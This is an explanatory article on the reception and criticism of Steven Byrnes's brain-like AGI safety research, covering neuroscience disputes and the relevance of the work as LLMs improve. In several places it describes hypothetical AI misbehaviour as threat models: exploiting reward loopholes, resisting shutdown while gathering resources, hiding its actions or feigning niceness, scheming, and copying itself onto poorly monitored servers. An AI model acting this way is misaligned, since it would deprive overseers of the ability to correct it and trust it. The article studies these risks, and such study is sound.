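# Reception and criticism of brain-like AGI safety research

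## The premise that AGI may be brain-like, and who works on it

Brain-like AGI safety is a small research area within AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what their makers intend. It concerns a hypothetical artificial general intelligence (AGI) that learns and thinks by the same main principles as the human brain. Its principal author is Steven Byrnes, a physicist by training and now a research fellow at the Astera Institute, a foundation in California. Byrnes set out the subject in fifteen blog posts, *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022), and has revised them several times since. He studies how people could use such an AGI safely, and he thinks nobody yet knows how.

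Byrnes uses "AGI" to mean something more demanding than a program that passes hard exams. His example in *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* (2026) is a system that writes a business plan, founds the company and grows it over some years to a billion dollars in annual revenue, without human intervention. People manage projects on that scale without help from any outside intelligence, and an AGI in this sense would too. He declines to draw an exact line between AGI and lesser AI, and says he has never needed to.

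### What counts as brain-like

Something in the human brain and its surroundings lets people figure things out. Byrnes calls an AGI brain-like if its code contains similar algorithmic ingredients and can do the same kinds of intelligent things for the same underlying reasons. The definition applies whether engineers copy those ingredients from neuroscience or discover them independently.

Byrnes calls an AGI brain-like if its algorithm resembles the brain's, regardless of its hardware or biology. He does not mean whole brain emulation, which would involve scanning a particular brain and simulating it in detail. A brain-like AGI need not be conscious or use spiking neurons, the artificial units that send brief pulses as brain cells do. It also need not have human motives, which is the exclusion that matters most for safety, and his baseline expectation is that it would want radically nonhuman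 things.

When a reader asked him for a practical test, Byrnes answered that the biggest single factor is whether the system uses actor-critic model-based reinforcement learning, a family of algorithms that the next part explains. He cautioned that the family is large and varied, so if a system uses one of these algorithms, there is only a good chance that some of the series applies to it.

Byrnes considers brain-like AGI alongside two other scenarios. One is prosaic AGI, which engineers would build by extending today's leading machine-learning methods, and the other covers everything else. The boundaries between them may well blur. Byrnes compares predicting the form of AGI with guessing in 1870 what human flight would look like. The Wright brothers learned a great deal from soaring birds, left out the flapping, and took propellers from airships, so several rival guesses would have been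 partly right.

### How an innate reward becomes a learned desire

Byrnes divides the brain into a Learning Subsystem and a Steering Subsystem. The Learning Subsystem includes the cortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain, and he says it starts life with no useful content. Genes supply a learning rule and the large-scale wiring, and experience supplies the rest, much as training fills an artificial neural network that began with random numbers. Many psychologists reject this claim about the cortex. The Steering Subsystem, chiefly the hypothalamus and brainstem at the base of the brain, holds specific reactions that evolution built. It also supplies the reward, a signal that marks pain as bad and eating when hungry as good.

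Reinforcement learning (RL) is the branch of machine learning in which a numerical reward shapes behaviour. Byrnes thinks the brain runs a version of RL in which the learner also builds a model of the world, so that it can consider a plan before acting on it. One component, the actor, proposes plans. Another, the critic, estimates how good each plan is, and the actual rewards correct those estimates.

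Suppose a hungry small child bites into a mango for the first time. Circuits in the Steering Subsystem respond to sugar in a hungry body, without needing any information about mangoes, and issue a reward of, say, 10 on an arbitrary scale. The critic's estimate for eating a mango starts at 0 and moves a tenth of the way toward 10 with each mango, reaching 1 after the first, 1.9 after the second and about 2.7 after the third. Meanwhile the world model comes to include the fact that mangoes come from the Saturday market. Soon the critic gives a good score to the thought of going to the market, and the child starts asking a parent to hurry up and find the shopping bag. The child now wants to go to the market, though the genome contains nothing about markets.

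Byrnes extends this account to everything people want, including compassion and justice. He argues that MuZero, a game-playing program that plans with a learned model, would make random moves forever if its reward were set to zero in every situation, and it certainly wouldn't start fighting for justice. He also cites research that found small groups of cells in the rodent hypothalamus that orchestrate parenting and sociability, just as others orchestrate aggression. The MuZero example is persuasive about algorithms like MuZero, but it can't by itself establish that the human brain is one of them. The rodent evidence needs a further step to support a claim about the human sense of justice.

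### The argument for working on it now

Put as a chain of premises, Byrnes's case runs roughly like this:

1. The human brain learns under an innate reward function, the rule that computes reward, and all human desires come from it directly or indirectly.
2. Future AGI may work in the same way.
3. If it does, its programmers will write the reward function, and they can write whatever they want.
4. Nobody knows a reward function that would yield an AGI that cares whether people live or die.
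5. So the problem needs work now, before someone builds the system.

Byrnes gives a probability of well over 50% that AGI will be similar enough to the brain for his series to be very relevant. One reason, which he gives in *“Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety” series just finished* (2022), is that understanding the brain well enough to build brain-like AGI is dramatically easier than understanding the brain. He likens it to training an image-recognition network, which an engineer can do without being able to explain how the finished network tells a cat from a dog. His other reason is a guess that large language models (LLMs), the systems behind today's chatbots, will level off before they reach AGI.

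The figure isn't based on a calculation, and the argument doesn't need it to be so high. In *My AGI safety research* (2025), Byrnes gives what he calls his diplomatic answer to why he doesn't work on LLMs. He says that no one can yet be sure what form AGI will take, so safety researchers should spread out over the possibilities, and far fewer of them are preparing for brain-like AGI than for LLMs. A reader who put the chance of brain-like AGI at 15% could accept that argument. His forecast of the date is just as imprecise. In January 2026 he expected superintelligent brain-like AGI in 5 to 25 years, but added that it might take more or less time.

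Byrnes imagines researchers with a nearly working system and a slot in the source code labelled "reward function". At first they do what RL researchers have always done, which is to try an obvious reward, watch the system exploit a loophole in it, switch the system off, patch the reward and try again. This works while the system is too weak to resist or to hide what it is doing. Past that point, he argues, the same routine fails catastrophically. He expects the researchers to then search the literature for a reward function that holds up, and he is trying to make sure the literature contains one.

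An indifferent AI would be dangerous because it could serve almost any preference about the distant future by gathering resources and preventing anyone from turning it off. AI safety researchers call this instrumental convergence. Byrnes does not think it inevitable, since it depends on the AI having such preferences. But he argues that an AI without them would not get much done, and that a less careful company would soon release one that had them.

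Some people Byrnes has talked to think that interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained networks, solves the problem because developers could look at what the AGI wants and fix it. Byrnes supports that research but doubts it would be enough. The AGI's world model might hold millions of unlabelled concepts, some of them hard to describe simply, such as the countless small habits of a charismatic salesperson. The model would also keep changing as the AGI learned, and a firm that paused to re-examine it each time would fall behind a firm that didn't.

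Byrnes also thinks his own two proposals have severe problems that may have no solution. One is to give the AGI good desires directly, such as a wish to follow the law, and hope that they survive as it keeps learning. The other is to work out how human social instincts operate and put something similar into the reward function. Some people turn out wise and kind, so this approach can succeed in at least one kind of mind. But he worries that social instincts produce decent behaviour only in a creature that thinks at human speed and lives among others of roughly equal power, conditions that an AGI might not meet. His plan for 2026 was to make progress either toward a solution, including pseudocode for reward functions and training environments, or toward a proof that none exists.

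### A threat to prepare for

Byrnes works on brain-like AGI safety but expects that brain-like AGI will probably kill everyone. People often assume that anyone who devotes a career to this work must be keen on the technology, as someone who works on the safety of rocket engines probably loves rockets. Byrnes compares himself to someone who works on earthquake safety, who does not love earthquakes but expects them to come regardless and wants buildings to stay up.

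He agrees that brain-like AGI would be a terrible thing to build, so that is not an objection to his research. A relevant objection is that nobody is likely to build it.

### Astera's two activities

Byrnes's employer, Astera, however, is trying to build something of the sort. Astera's founder, Jed McCaleb, also co-founded the organisation that maintains the open-source Stellar Network. McCaleb and Astera have funded Byrnes since August 2022. In 2019, Byrnes was writing about AGI safety as a hobby. His work consists of reading, thinking and publishing posts. He has at least one colleague, Seth Herd, who in 2025 caught a mistake in a draft on social drives that was serious enough for Byrnes to rethink and rewrite all of it.

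Astera's AGI team is a separate activity. It was called Obelisk for years, and an older Astera page, *AGI Program*, described it as an exploratory attempt to engineer AGI with guidance from neuroscience. The current page, *Neuro-AI*, keeps most of that description under a new name. The team does not have to raise money, earn a profit or publish. It works on questions such as how an agent can keep learning in a changing environment, how it can tell which of its many past actions earned a rare reward, and how higher-level planning arises. These questions concern the learning algorithm, whereas Byrnes concentrates on the reward function that would steer it.

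In February 2026, McCaleb announced in *Dileep George joins Astera to lead its neuro-inspired AGI effort* that George had left Google DeepMind to become Astera's Head of AI. George had earlier worked at Numenta, where he helped develop a theory of how the neocortex learns, and at Vicarious, whose software became known for breaking text CAPTCHAs, the distorted words that websites use to keep out bots. Byrnes thinks George would probably endorse most of the learning-from-scratch hypothesis, so the two may disagree more about how to use knowledge of the brain than about how the brain works.

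McCaleb committed over $1 billion to the effort over the coming decade. It has two linked divisions. George's builds AI systems, and Astera Neuro, with Doris Tsao as chief scientist, studies how the brain produces perception and intelligence. McCaleb gives no breakdown of the money and does not mention Byrnes's research. He presents brain-inspired AI as a promising route to safe and aligned AGI, which is much more hopeful than anything Byrnes has written about it.

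On 27 November the *South China Morning Post* reported that Tsao was leaving the University of California, Berkeley, to set up a laboratory at a new university in Hangzhou. The Transmitter's *Contrary to news report, Doris Tsao ‘not moving to China’* (2026) corrected this on 2 December. Tsao does plan to leave Berkeley, but for Astera, and she will stay in California to launch Astera Neuro. She intends to study consciousness there and to engineer it, which goes well beyond Byrnes's definition of brain-like AGI.

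### Who has responded

Byrnes publishes most of his work on blogs, and much of the response has come in blog comments and conversations. The podcast Brain Inspired introduced his ideas to neuroscience listeners when it interviewed him for *BI 151 Steve Byrnes* (2022), and the Future of Life Institute's *Brain-like AGI and why it’s Dangerous (with Steven Byrnes)* (2025) presented them to an AI-risk audience. Several people told Byrnes that they wanted to cite his series but could not, or would not, cite blog posts, so in 2025 he turned it into a 200-page PDF.

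The agenda has a small but recognised place in alignment research. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, an annual catalogue of the field, lists "Brainlike-AGI Safety" among approaches that seek assurances about an AI's outputs from the way people build it. It credits the agenda with six outputs for the year, compared with 44 for the study of "sparse coding" in language models, a branch of interpretability. The compilers spent only about two hours on each entry, so the listing is evidence that the agenda is visible, but not that anyone has checked it. According to the review, technical critiques of alignment agendas are somewhat rare in general.

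Existing criticism falls into three disputes. The first, about neuroscience, is whether the cortex learns from scratch and whether the brain's innate machinery is as separate from it as Byrnes believes. The second is whether brain-like AGI safety research is relevant, since LLMs keep improving and may reach AGI before anything brain-like does. The third is whether brain-inspired AI research, including the work Astera funds, adds to the danger.

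## Disputes over the neuroscience

Byrnes's two main claims about the brain are that most of it, including the cortex, learns from scratch, and that all human motives trace back to rewards from the hypothalamus and brainstem. Neuroscientists rarely argue about the first claim in those terms, and Byrnes suspects that most have never asked which parts of the brain learn from scratch. A veteran of the field told him that the question sounded too much like the "nature versus nurture" debate, which everyone enjoyed in the 1990s and then got sick of. One of the most detailed objections to the first claim is in the comments on his blog post.

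### What learning from scratch allows

Byrnes defines the term in *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*, the second post of his series, which he last revised in January 2026. A part of the brain learns from scratch if its outputs at first help the animal no more often than chance, and become useful only as that part learns.

Byrnes applies this to the cortex and the striatum, a group of structures beneath the cortex that helps select actions. Together they fill about 80% of the human brain. He also includes the cerebellum, at the back of the head, which fills about another 10%. He originally put the total at 96%, but in 2024 he lowered it to "more than 90%" after deciding that he had included too much.

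The claim allows a great deal to be innate. Genes can specify the learning rule, the large-scale wiring, and settings such as how fast each region learns and at what age. Byrnes says the cortex could contain 50,000 wildly different learning algorithms in 50,000 places and still fit the claim, though he doubts that it does. He rules out only useful content stored in the adjustable connections before any learning has happened.

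Byrnes accepts that animals have innate behaviour. Mice, for example, have a brainstem circuit that detects an approaching bird and connects directly to another that makes them run. A behaviour can also be innate in the ordinary sense and still involve learning from scratch. Byrnes imagines a bird whose brainstem can recognise good song but has no instructions for producing it, so the bird has to learn to sing by trial and error.

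### The evidence for it

If the cortex starts out useless, something else must control whatever newborns do well. Byrnes cites a 2023 paper by Blumberg and Adolph, who argue that the cortex has no control over eye, face, head or limb movements at birth and gains it slowly over the first year and beyond. But he is wary of the literature on newborns. Psychologists have argued for decades over whether newborns imitate an adult who sticks out a tongue, because flashing lights and bursts of music also make them stick out their tongues. A three-month-old has also had about 4 million waking seconds to learn, and some learning may take place in the womb.

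Byrnes's second piece of evidence is that the cortex looks broadly similar throughout, although different areas handle vision, language and movement. A single learning algorithm could produce that result if each area received different inputs, and Byrnes cannot see how else to explain it.

The third concerns granule cells, tiny neurons that mix incoming signals in many combinations before passing them on. An adult cerebellum has about 50 billion of them, and the human genome holds less than a gigabyte of information, so Byrnes doubts that genes dictate each connection and thinks the connections are random at the smallest scale. Genetically identical fruit flies differ in the wiring of the corresponding cells. If the mixing is random, the cells downstream have to learn what the mixed signals mean.

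But Byrnes's main reason for believing these assumptions is that he has spent years using them to explain facts about psychology and keeps finding explanations that satisfy him. That is a reason to keep working on the theory, but it is weaker evidence for anyone else because he both proposes and judges the explanations.

### Jan's objection

Jan, a computational neuroscientist who trained at the Max Planck Institute for Brain Research, asked why evolution would leave the cortex blank if it could give it a head start. Jan argued that animals have always needed to see edges, so a cortex that already responded to edges at particular angles would save an infant a lot of time. Jan first called learning from scratch computationally intractable, then withdrew that claim and called it impractical because an animal has a lot to learn in little time.

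Byrnes replied that a head start does not have to consist of stored content. A convolutional network, a common design for image recognition, learns from scratch because it begins with random connection strengths, but its layout gives it a strong innate bias towards patterns among neighbouring pixels. Jan agreed that learning from scratch and innate bias were compatible, but saw little point in insisting that connection strengths start out unbiased, because an innate learning rule could, in an extreme case, set every connection to its adult value in its first step.

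The definition of learning from scratch has a serious problem. If the learning rule can contain anything, almost any finding about innate structure is compatible with learning from scratch, and the claim has little content. Byrnes needs the rule to be a general one that extracts patterns from data, and he argues elsewhere that it must be fairly simple.

Jan also cited experiments in which researchers kept animals' eyelids closed from birth and then recorded from the visual cortex. The neurons there already preferred edges at particular angles, in an orderly arrangement. The connections between two layers of the cortex are also specific rather than random, at least by the time researchers measure them, which counts against extending the granule-cell argument from the cerebellum to the cortex. Jan conceded that the argument holds for the cerebellum and the fruit fly.

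Byrnes asked whether the same would be true without retinal waves, bursts of activity that sweep across the eye before it can see. He had suggested that the waves might serve as fake training data. Jan answered that blocking them disrupts the cortex substantially, about as much as being born without eyes. Some mutant mice have less coordinated waves, and these mice fail to track moving stripes.

The closed-eyelid experiments therefore refute the crude idea that the visual cortex is a blank slate until the eyes open, but they are compatible with Byrnes's account because the cortex might have learned from the waves. The wave experiments fit his account well but do not prove it, since a cortex with some useful initial wiring might also need activity to maintain or refine that wiring. Distinguishing the two explanations would require showing that a cortical circuit did something useful before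 any patterned activity had reached it.

Jan also asked when learning from scratch is supposed to start, such as when the first synapses form or at birth. Brains grow new connections and prune old ones while they learn, so they have no obvious equivalent of the moment when a programmer fills a network with random numbers. Byrnes proposed asking instead whether code that did the same useful things as the cortex, for the same reasons, might look like a learning-from-scratch algorithm. Jan found this conceivable, and added that whatever evolution put into the cortex was probably not strictly necessary, though a program without it might take longer to train.

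### Innate structure elsewhere

In *A critique of pure learning* (2019), the neuroscientist Tony Zador argued that animals owe much of their ability to innate mechanisms rather than to clever learning. Byrnes complains that Zador treats the brain as a whole and never considers that the cortex might differ wildly from the brainstem. Byrnes has a point, because an animal that walks or hides soon after birth could be relying on its brainstem. Such cases show that brains do not learn everything, but Byrnes does not claim that they do. The cases would count against him only if the cortex turned out to direct the behaviour.

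György Buzsáki's book *The Brain from Inside Out* presents a subtler challenge. Buzsáki holds that developing brains generate rich patterns of firing without any sensory experience, like a dictionary of nonsense words, and that experience then attaches meanings to some of them. Byrnes accepts this and compares it to the "lottery ticket" hypothesis in machine learning, that a large random network contains, by luck, a few small subnetworks well suited to the task, which training brings out. Organised firing before experience would therefore contradict him only if the patterns helped the animal before it had learned what to do with them.

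Other researchers disagree with Byrnes outright. He expects opposition from most evolutionary psychologists, including Steven Pinker, who think evolution built specialised mental modules, and from cognitive scientists such as Joshua Tenenbaum. People who speak of "evolutionary pretraining" also reject his view, because they think the cortex starts as a network that evolution has already trained.

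### Whether all motives start in the hypothalamus and brainstem

Byrnes's division of the brain resembles Paul MacLean's "triune brain", which had a reptilian core for instinct, an older mammalian layer for emotion and a neocortex for reason, each added on top of the last. Specialists in brain evolution reject MacLean's model because other vertebrates have counterparts of the cortex, and because evolution altered the old parts of the brain as well as the new ones.

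Byrnes calls the "old brain versus new brain" school slightly dubious, and he mostly stopped using the word "neocortex" partly to avoid sounding like it. His Learning Subsystem includes the cerebellum, the striatum and the hippocampus, which are all ancient, so his division of the brain doesn't follow evolutionary age. He also accepts that the ancestors of mammals had a simpler cortex, and thinks it ran a version of the same algorithm. In his account, reason does not hold instinct in check, because every plan that a person considers depends on a learned estimate of reward. The standard criticism of the triune brain therefore does not refute his theory, though the theory could still be wrong for other reasons.

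A harder problem for the theory is explaining how the brainstem can trigger shame when someone makes a mistake in front of an admired scientist, since the brainstem has no concept of a scientist. Byrnes proposes a set of circuits that he calls Thought Assessors. Each one learns to predict a particular reaction of the Steering Subsystem from whatever the cortex is currently representing, strengthening the inputs that help it predict and weakening the rest. For example, a baby laughs when tickled because an innate circuit detects mild danger in a safe setting. An assessor learns which thoughts precede the laughter, and years later it responds to a joke that involves no physical danger.

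Adam Marblestone, a former Google DeepMind neuroscience researcher who now runs the non-profit Convergent Research, presents this theory favourably in his Asterisk magazine essay *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*. He calls Byrnes's work a remarkable synthesis and agrees that some of the most relevant insights for AI alignment will come from studying how the brain trains itself.

Marblestone had reasons to be receptive to Byrnes's theory. He and two colleagues had written *Towards an Integration of Deep Learning and Neuroscience* (2016), and he says he first proposed that year that evolution gave the brain many specialised cost functions to train different parts of the cortex. Cost functions are rules that score how well something is going. Byrnes's theory also proposes where the brain computes these scores and how that machinery connects to learned concepts. The Dwarkesh Podcast's *Adam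 Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain* summed up Marblestone's position: the brain's secret is its reward functions, not its architecture.

The essay cites a 2023 *Nature* paper by Fei Chen and colleagues, who found that a disproportionate share of the mouse brain's distinct cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. One would expect this if evolution put detailed instructions there and a more generic learner in the cortex. But the evidence is indirect, because the hypothalamus also regulates hormones, temperature and thirst, which might require many cell types regardless of how the cortex learns.

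Songbirds provide a closer test. A young bird memorises an adult's song and then practises thousands of times. During practice, its dopamine neurons, which carry reward signals, respond as its notes get closer to the remembered song or further from it, so a reward can depend on something the animal has learned, as the theory requires. These signals weaken when the bird sings to a potential mate. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which send signals to different compartments of a learning centre. This suggests that brains can train many assessors at once.

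None of this shows that human pride or a sense of justice works in the same way. Marblestone writes that the theory is far from validated in its details. He says that testing it now would be something of a fishing expedition, and that a proper test would probably take very large brain-mapping projects and more than a few years.

### Blake Richards on generality and alignment

Blake Richards, a neuroscientist and AI researcher at McGill University and the Mila institute in Montreal, agrees with Byrnes that the cortex runs a learning algorithm but does not share the fear of AGI. He explained why in an interview with the podcaster Michaël Trazzi, who published excerpts as *Blake Richards on why he is skeptical of existential risk* (2022).

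Richards began from the "no free lunch" theorem, which shows that no learning algorithm can outperform all others across every possible task. He acknowledged that the theorem covers many bizarre tasks that nobody cares about, but he still doubted that any one system would ever fold proteins, manage traffic, create new materials and chat about a grandmother's visit. He argued that an AI good at writing code might produce a better coder, but that this would not make the new coder better at everything or teach it to manipulate the people controlling it. He feared human misuse far more than an AI with bad aims of its own, saying that AI would "always reflect our own evils to us".

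In *Response to Blake Richards* (2022), Byrnes changed the question from whether one system could fold proteins and manage traffic to whether it could *build* a system for each. He imagined giving the young mathematician John von Neumann the relevant literature, a computer cluster and 30 years for each problem. Byrnes argued that von Neumann might well succeed at several of them, because working out what to build draws on much the same ability in each case. He added that an AGI could copy itself, or train a specialist for whatever it did badly.

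Richards had already accepted that an AI could be as general as a human, and that a society of specialists is good at many things. He questioned whether such a society should count as an AGI, and Byrnes said it absolutely should. This part of the dispute is largely about the definition of AGI. Richards also made a prediction about coding systems, which has held up poorly because the models that now lead at programming also converse, explain and persuade. One reader of the interview added that a coding AI might not need to manipulate anyone if it could break into a poorly monitored server and run copies of itself there.

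On alignment, Byrnes replied that misuse and loss of control can both be real problems, and that one is no reason to ignore the other. The same learning algorithm can also serve opposite goals. AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess, would learn to lose on purpose with superhuman skill if given a different reward. An AGI might therefore develop aims that come from a badly chosen reward rather than from anyone's evils. Byrnes thought the real disagreement was over probability. Richards considered superintelligence unlikely enough this century that irresponsible use of "dumb AI" was the greater worry, while Byrnes put the chance of catastrophe from out-of-control AGI within 20 years well above 10%.

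### Whether anyone could build it

Some people accept Byrnes's description of the brain but think the brain is far too complicated to imitate. He replies that a learning algorithm is much simpler than what it learns. The cortex may have 180 distinguishable areas, but engineers could copy that layout from published neuroscience, and some of it may be unnecessary, since infants sometimes recover fully from brain damage. People have also lived independently and held jobs without a cerebellum. Humans invented quantum mechanics, though nothing in our ancestors' surroundings prepared us for it, and Byrnes finds it easier to believe that this was the work of a general learner than of a vast collection of special-purpose tricks.

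These arguments make it hard to rule out success, but they don't show that it is likely by any given date. An infant's recovery shows that brain tissue is flexible, but a flexible algorithm could still be very hard to discover. Byrnes claims only that nobody should be confident either way, and that the work might take 5 years or 100.

Many neuroscientists think that studying the brain can speed up AI. In *Toward Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence*, Zador, Richards and colleagues (2022) called for investment in basic research for that purpose. The paper's 27 authors, who include Marblestone and Astera's Doris Tsao, evidently agree that engineers can learn from the cortex, even though some of them disagree about how much the cortex learns.

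Another objection is that intelligence needs a body, trial and error, and a society to cooperate with. Byrnes's definition of brain-like AGI leaves room for all three, because it refers to ingredients in the brain and its environment. If learning turned out to require a body, engineers could supply a robotic or simulated one. Byrnes also expects AGIs to work in teams and to hire people for physical tasks. These requirements might affect the cost and speed of development, but they give no reason to think the project is impossible.

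Others argue that silicon chips can't match neurons, which use very little energy. Byrnes notes that chips switch about 10 million times faster than neurons. Even if chips were 100,000 times worse at splitting work into parallel parts, an AGI could still think 100 times faster than a person.

He also argued that energy would not be an obstacle, but he underestimated the cost. He wrote that a machine using 10,000 times as much power as a brain would still cost less in electricity than his local minimum wage, then $14.25 an hour in Massachusetts. He assumed that a brain uses 12 watts, so the machine would draw 120 kilowatts and cost $12 an hour at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. The AI safety researcher Adam Gleave pointed out that the usual figure for a brain is 20 watts. The machine would then draw 200 kilowatts and cost $18 an hour even at 9 cents per kilowatt-hour. Gleave had recently received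 a data-centre quote of about 40 cents, which would raise the cost to about $80 an hour.

Byrnes checked his sources, decided that 20 watts was the better figure, and cut the multiplier from 10,000 to 1,000. The machine would then draw 20 kilowatts and cost $2 an hour to run at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, or $8 an hour at Gleave's data-centre rate. Gleave thought that people would build a demonstration even at the higher price, but that a machine so expensive to run might not change much unless it did highly skilled work. Both multipliers are hypothetical because the algorithm has not been written, so nobody knows how efficiently a chip would run it.

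### Which claims the safety argument needs

Byrnes's warning could hold even if much of this neuroscience is wrong. It does not depend on whether the brain's learning parts fill 90% of its volume or 60%, whether granule cells connect at random, or whether the cortex is uniform. Byrnes says that uniformity does not affect his view of how hard the brain is to reverse-engineer. AGI would not have to be cheap for the warning to apply, as long as somebody would pay to run it.

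If an AGI learns its own concepts, a programmer who wants it to care about human welfare can't simply write that into the reward function. At the start of training the system may have no such concept, and later the concept is somewhere in unlabelled data. This difficulty would arise even if Jan is right that the human cortex has a head start, provided that engineers can build a working system without copying that head start.

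The argument also depends on human decency being separable from human intelligence. If evolution had built compassion into the cortex's learning machinery, so that nobody could reproduce the intelligence without it, a brain-like AGI would start with some concern for others. Byrnes would then have much less reason to expect radically nonhuman motives. The mouse and songbird studies make his separation plausible for a few drives in a few species, but it is still a conjecture for human compassion.

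The exact anatomy matters more to his proposal to imitate human social instincts than to his warning. If those instincts depend on innate circuits in the cortex, a search confined to the hypothalamus and brainstem would miss part of what he needs to copy.

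## Doubts about relevance as language models improve

Byrnes could be right about the brain and still be preparing for a machine that nobody builds, or that arrives long after LLMs have transformed the world. That worry has grown since 2022 as LLMs have improved. The case that his research is relevant has four parts:

1. LLMs will not reach AGI as Byrnes defines it.
2. A system that works like the brain eventually will.
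3. Little of what researchers learn about keeping LLMs safe will apply to that system.
4. Separate safety research is therefore worth doing now, even if LLMs might reach AGI after all.

### Whether LLMs will reach AGI

Byrnes's test is still whether an AI can found and run a billion-dollar company without human help. When he revised the opening post of his series in June 2026, he wrote that LLMs fell comically short of it. If people were like LLMs, he argued, they could do small parts of running a company, but angels would have to keep stepping in to assign tasks and hold the project together. He thinks LLM enthusiasts miss this because LLMs' exam answers impress them so much.

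Later evidence is mixed. METR, which evaluates AI models, measures progress by "time horizon". A model with a one-hour horizon completes half the tasks that take a skilled person an hour. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that horizons on its largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers.

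A company with 1,000 employees uses about 10 million working hours in five years. Going from 27 hours to 10 million takes about 18.5 doublings, or five and a half years at METR's rate. LLMs could therefore fail Byrnes's test badly today and still pass it fairly soon. This isn't a forecast, because the trend may not last and running a company can't be graded against known answers.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found more to support Byrnes when it gave six recent models tasks from its own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026) reported that no model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% against that standard and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two score about the same on Epoch's benchmark index. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on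 first attempts and struggled to identify the key findings, though two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre.

Byrnes is right that benchmark scores can hide large differences in practical ability. But 82% of an employee's standard is not comically short. The models have not shown that they can run a project for years, and Byrnes has a more specific explanation for that.

In older comments, written when AutoGPT (a program that had an LLM give itself instructions) barely worked, Byrnes said that LLMs could not gradually learn to understand an unfamiliar system by spending a long time with it, as a trainee mechanic does with engines. He admitted that this was hard to test, because a model might already know how to do whatever task the tester chose. Inventing a new scientific field would demonstrate the ability, but he thought that test was too hard to be useful.

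Byrnes developed the point in *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), the second of two posts on how AGI might arrive and why it would be dangerous. He argued that science advances because people generate ideas, select the good ones and build on them indefinitely. A person who notices that a belief makes no sense can drop it for good. An LLM's connection strengths normally stay fixed after training, so anything it works out in use lasts only as long as it stays in the text the model is processing. Byrnes thought this prevented LLMs from really accumulating knowledge.

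Engineers could try to add continual learning to LLMs. In *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (2026), Byrnes replied that any such ability would come from the code that collects new data and retrains the model in a loop, not from imitating people. Even if that is true, it doesn't show that the code is hard to write, a question he left aside. One commenter in a related discussion agreed that LLMs need more than a long context, but said that reasoning from this belief had made their own predictions worse. The commenter now leaned towards betting that modest changes, such as occasional retraining on a model's own reasoning, would be enough.

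Byrnes has not changed his mind since June. On 4 December 2026, two weeks after METR's report, he published a new edition of *My AGI safety research*. He wrote that his main threat model was the same as in 2019, and he still described the cortex's learning algorithm as different from LLMs and more powerful. However, in *Foom & Doom 2* he said that although he did not think LLMs could become AGI, he was not confident enough to dismiss the possibility, and he endorsed thinking very hard about it.

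### Whether the successor would resemble a brain

If LLMs did level off, their successor could still be something Byrnes has not prepared for. In 2022, Jan Kirchner and Sam Nellessen wrote a guide for people with backgrounds like theirs, in cognitive science or neuroscience, who were considering work in AI safety. They gave a pessimistic and an optimistic case. The pessimistic case was that brain-like AGI is "not on the table". On this view, AI developers have no incentive to follow the brain's design, and may be right to ignore it, because people understand the brain even less than they understand AI safety.

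In the optimistic case, AI safety is a young field in which people with unusual training can make easy discoveries. Kirchner and Nellessen recommended engaging with Byrnes's series as a potentially very valuable project. They also suggested that AGI might develop brain-like features, such as a modular structure, without anyone copying them from the brain.

The argument about incentives looks weaker now that McCaleb has committed over $1 billion to brain-inspired AI. Byrnes's prediction also doesn't require anyone to copy the brain, since his definition of brain-like AGI includes systems whose engineers reinvent the same methods. But such a broad definition makes the prediction harder to check, because two people could disagree about whether the same successful system was brain-like.

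Jacob Cannell would say that engineers have already reinvented the brain's methods. He argued in *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* (2015) that the brain is a general-purpose learner, and has since argued that it works on much the same principles as modern machine learning. If so, brain-like AGI and prosaic AGI may be the same thing, and mainstream safety researchers are already working on both.

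Byrnes argued in *Foom & Doom 2* that machine learning is too broad a category to settle the matter. He accepts that the brain can be called a machine-learning system. But the category includes both LLMs and MuZero, the game-playing program, and he thinks brain-like AGI would be closer to MuZero for safety purposes. This answers Cannell's broad claim well, but Byrnes still has to say which ingredients today's systems lack.

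Byrnes's opening post originally mentioned ingredients that seemed mostly or totally absent from the most popular algorithms. His example was the ability to form a thought, such as "I'm going to the store", that combines immediate actions with predictions and a flexible plan. After a reader asked whether an LLM agent that plans by reasoning step by step might qualify, Byrnes deleted the whole passage. He still believed that something like it was true, but said it would take some work to pin down and was not very relevant to the post. The episode shows how quickly a list of what AI lacks can go out of date, though it does not show that LLMs have the missing ingredient.

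### Why LLM safety might not carry over

In *Sympathy for both sides of the egregious misalignment debate* (2026), Byrnes wrote that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think AI progress leads directly to a scheming superintelligence unless someone makes a technical breakthrough. He said almost everyone who works on LLMs disagrees, though many of them also worry about scheming. Byrnes thinks both sides have a point, because the people who study LLMs are looking at an unusual kind of AI.

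Pretraining, the first stage of training an LLM, uses no rewards and only makes the model better at predicting text. If the next letter in a document is "a", the model becomes more likely to output "a" in that context. Pretraining thus turns observations of what people wrote directly into the model's own behaviour. Byrnes says nothing like this happens in a brain. Someone who watches a skateboarder learns what skateboarding looks like, but takes it up only if they want to, which may well depend on whether they admire or despise the skateboarder.

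People who write kindly are usually not plotting against their readers, and a model that copies their behaviour tends to copy their sincerity too, so Byrnes accepts the niceness of LLMs as some evidence that they are safe. A brain-like AGI, by contrast, would learn as a fact about the world that people are kind to one another, without coming to want to be kind itself. If it seemed nice, he would assume it was pretending, unless someone had found a reward function that made it care about being kind.

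One reader doubted that human social learning depends on reward to this extent. The reader suggested that infants might learn from the people around them that hidden objects still exist, and that kindness might spread in the same way. Byrnes cited a study in which newborn chicks that had never met another animal acted as if hidden objects still existed. He added that people in every culture know they could be mean, so being kind is a choice that depends on what they want. The reader conceded the main point.

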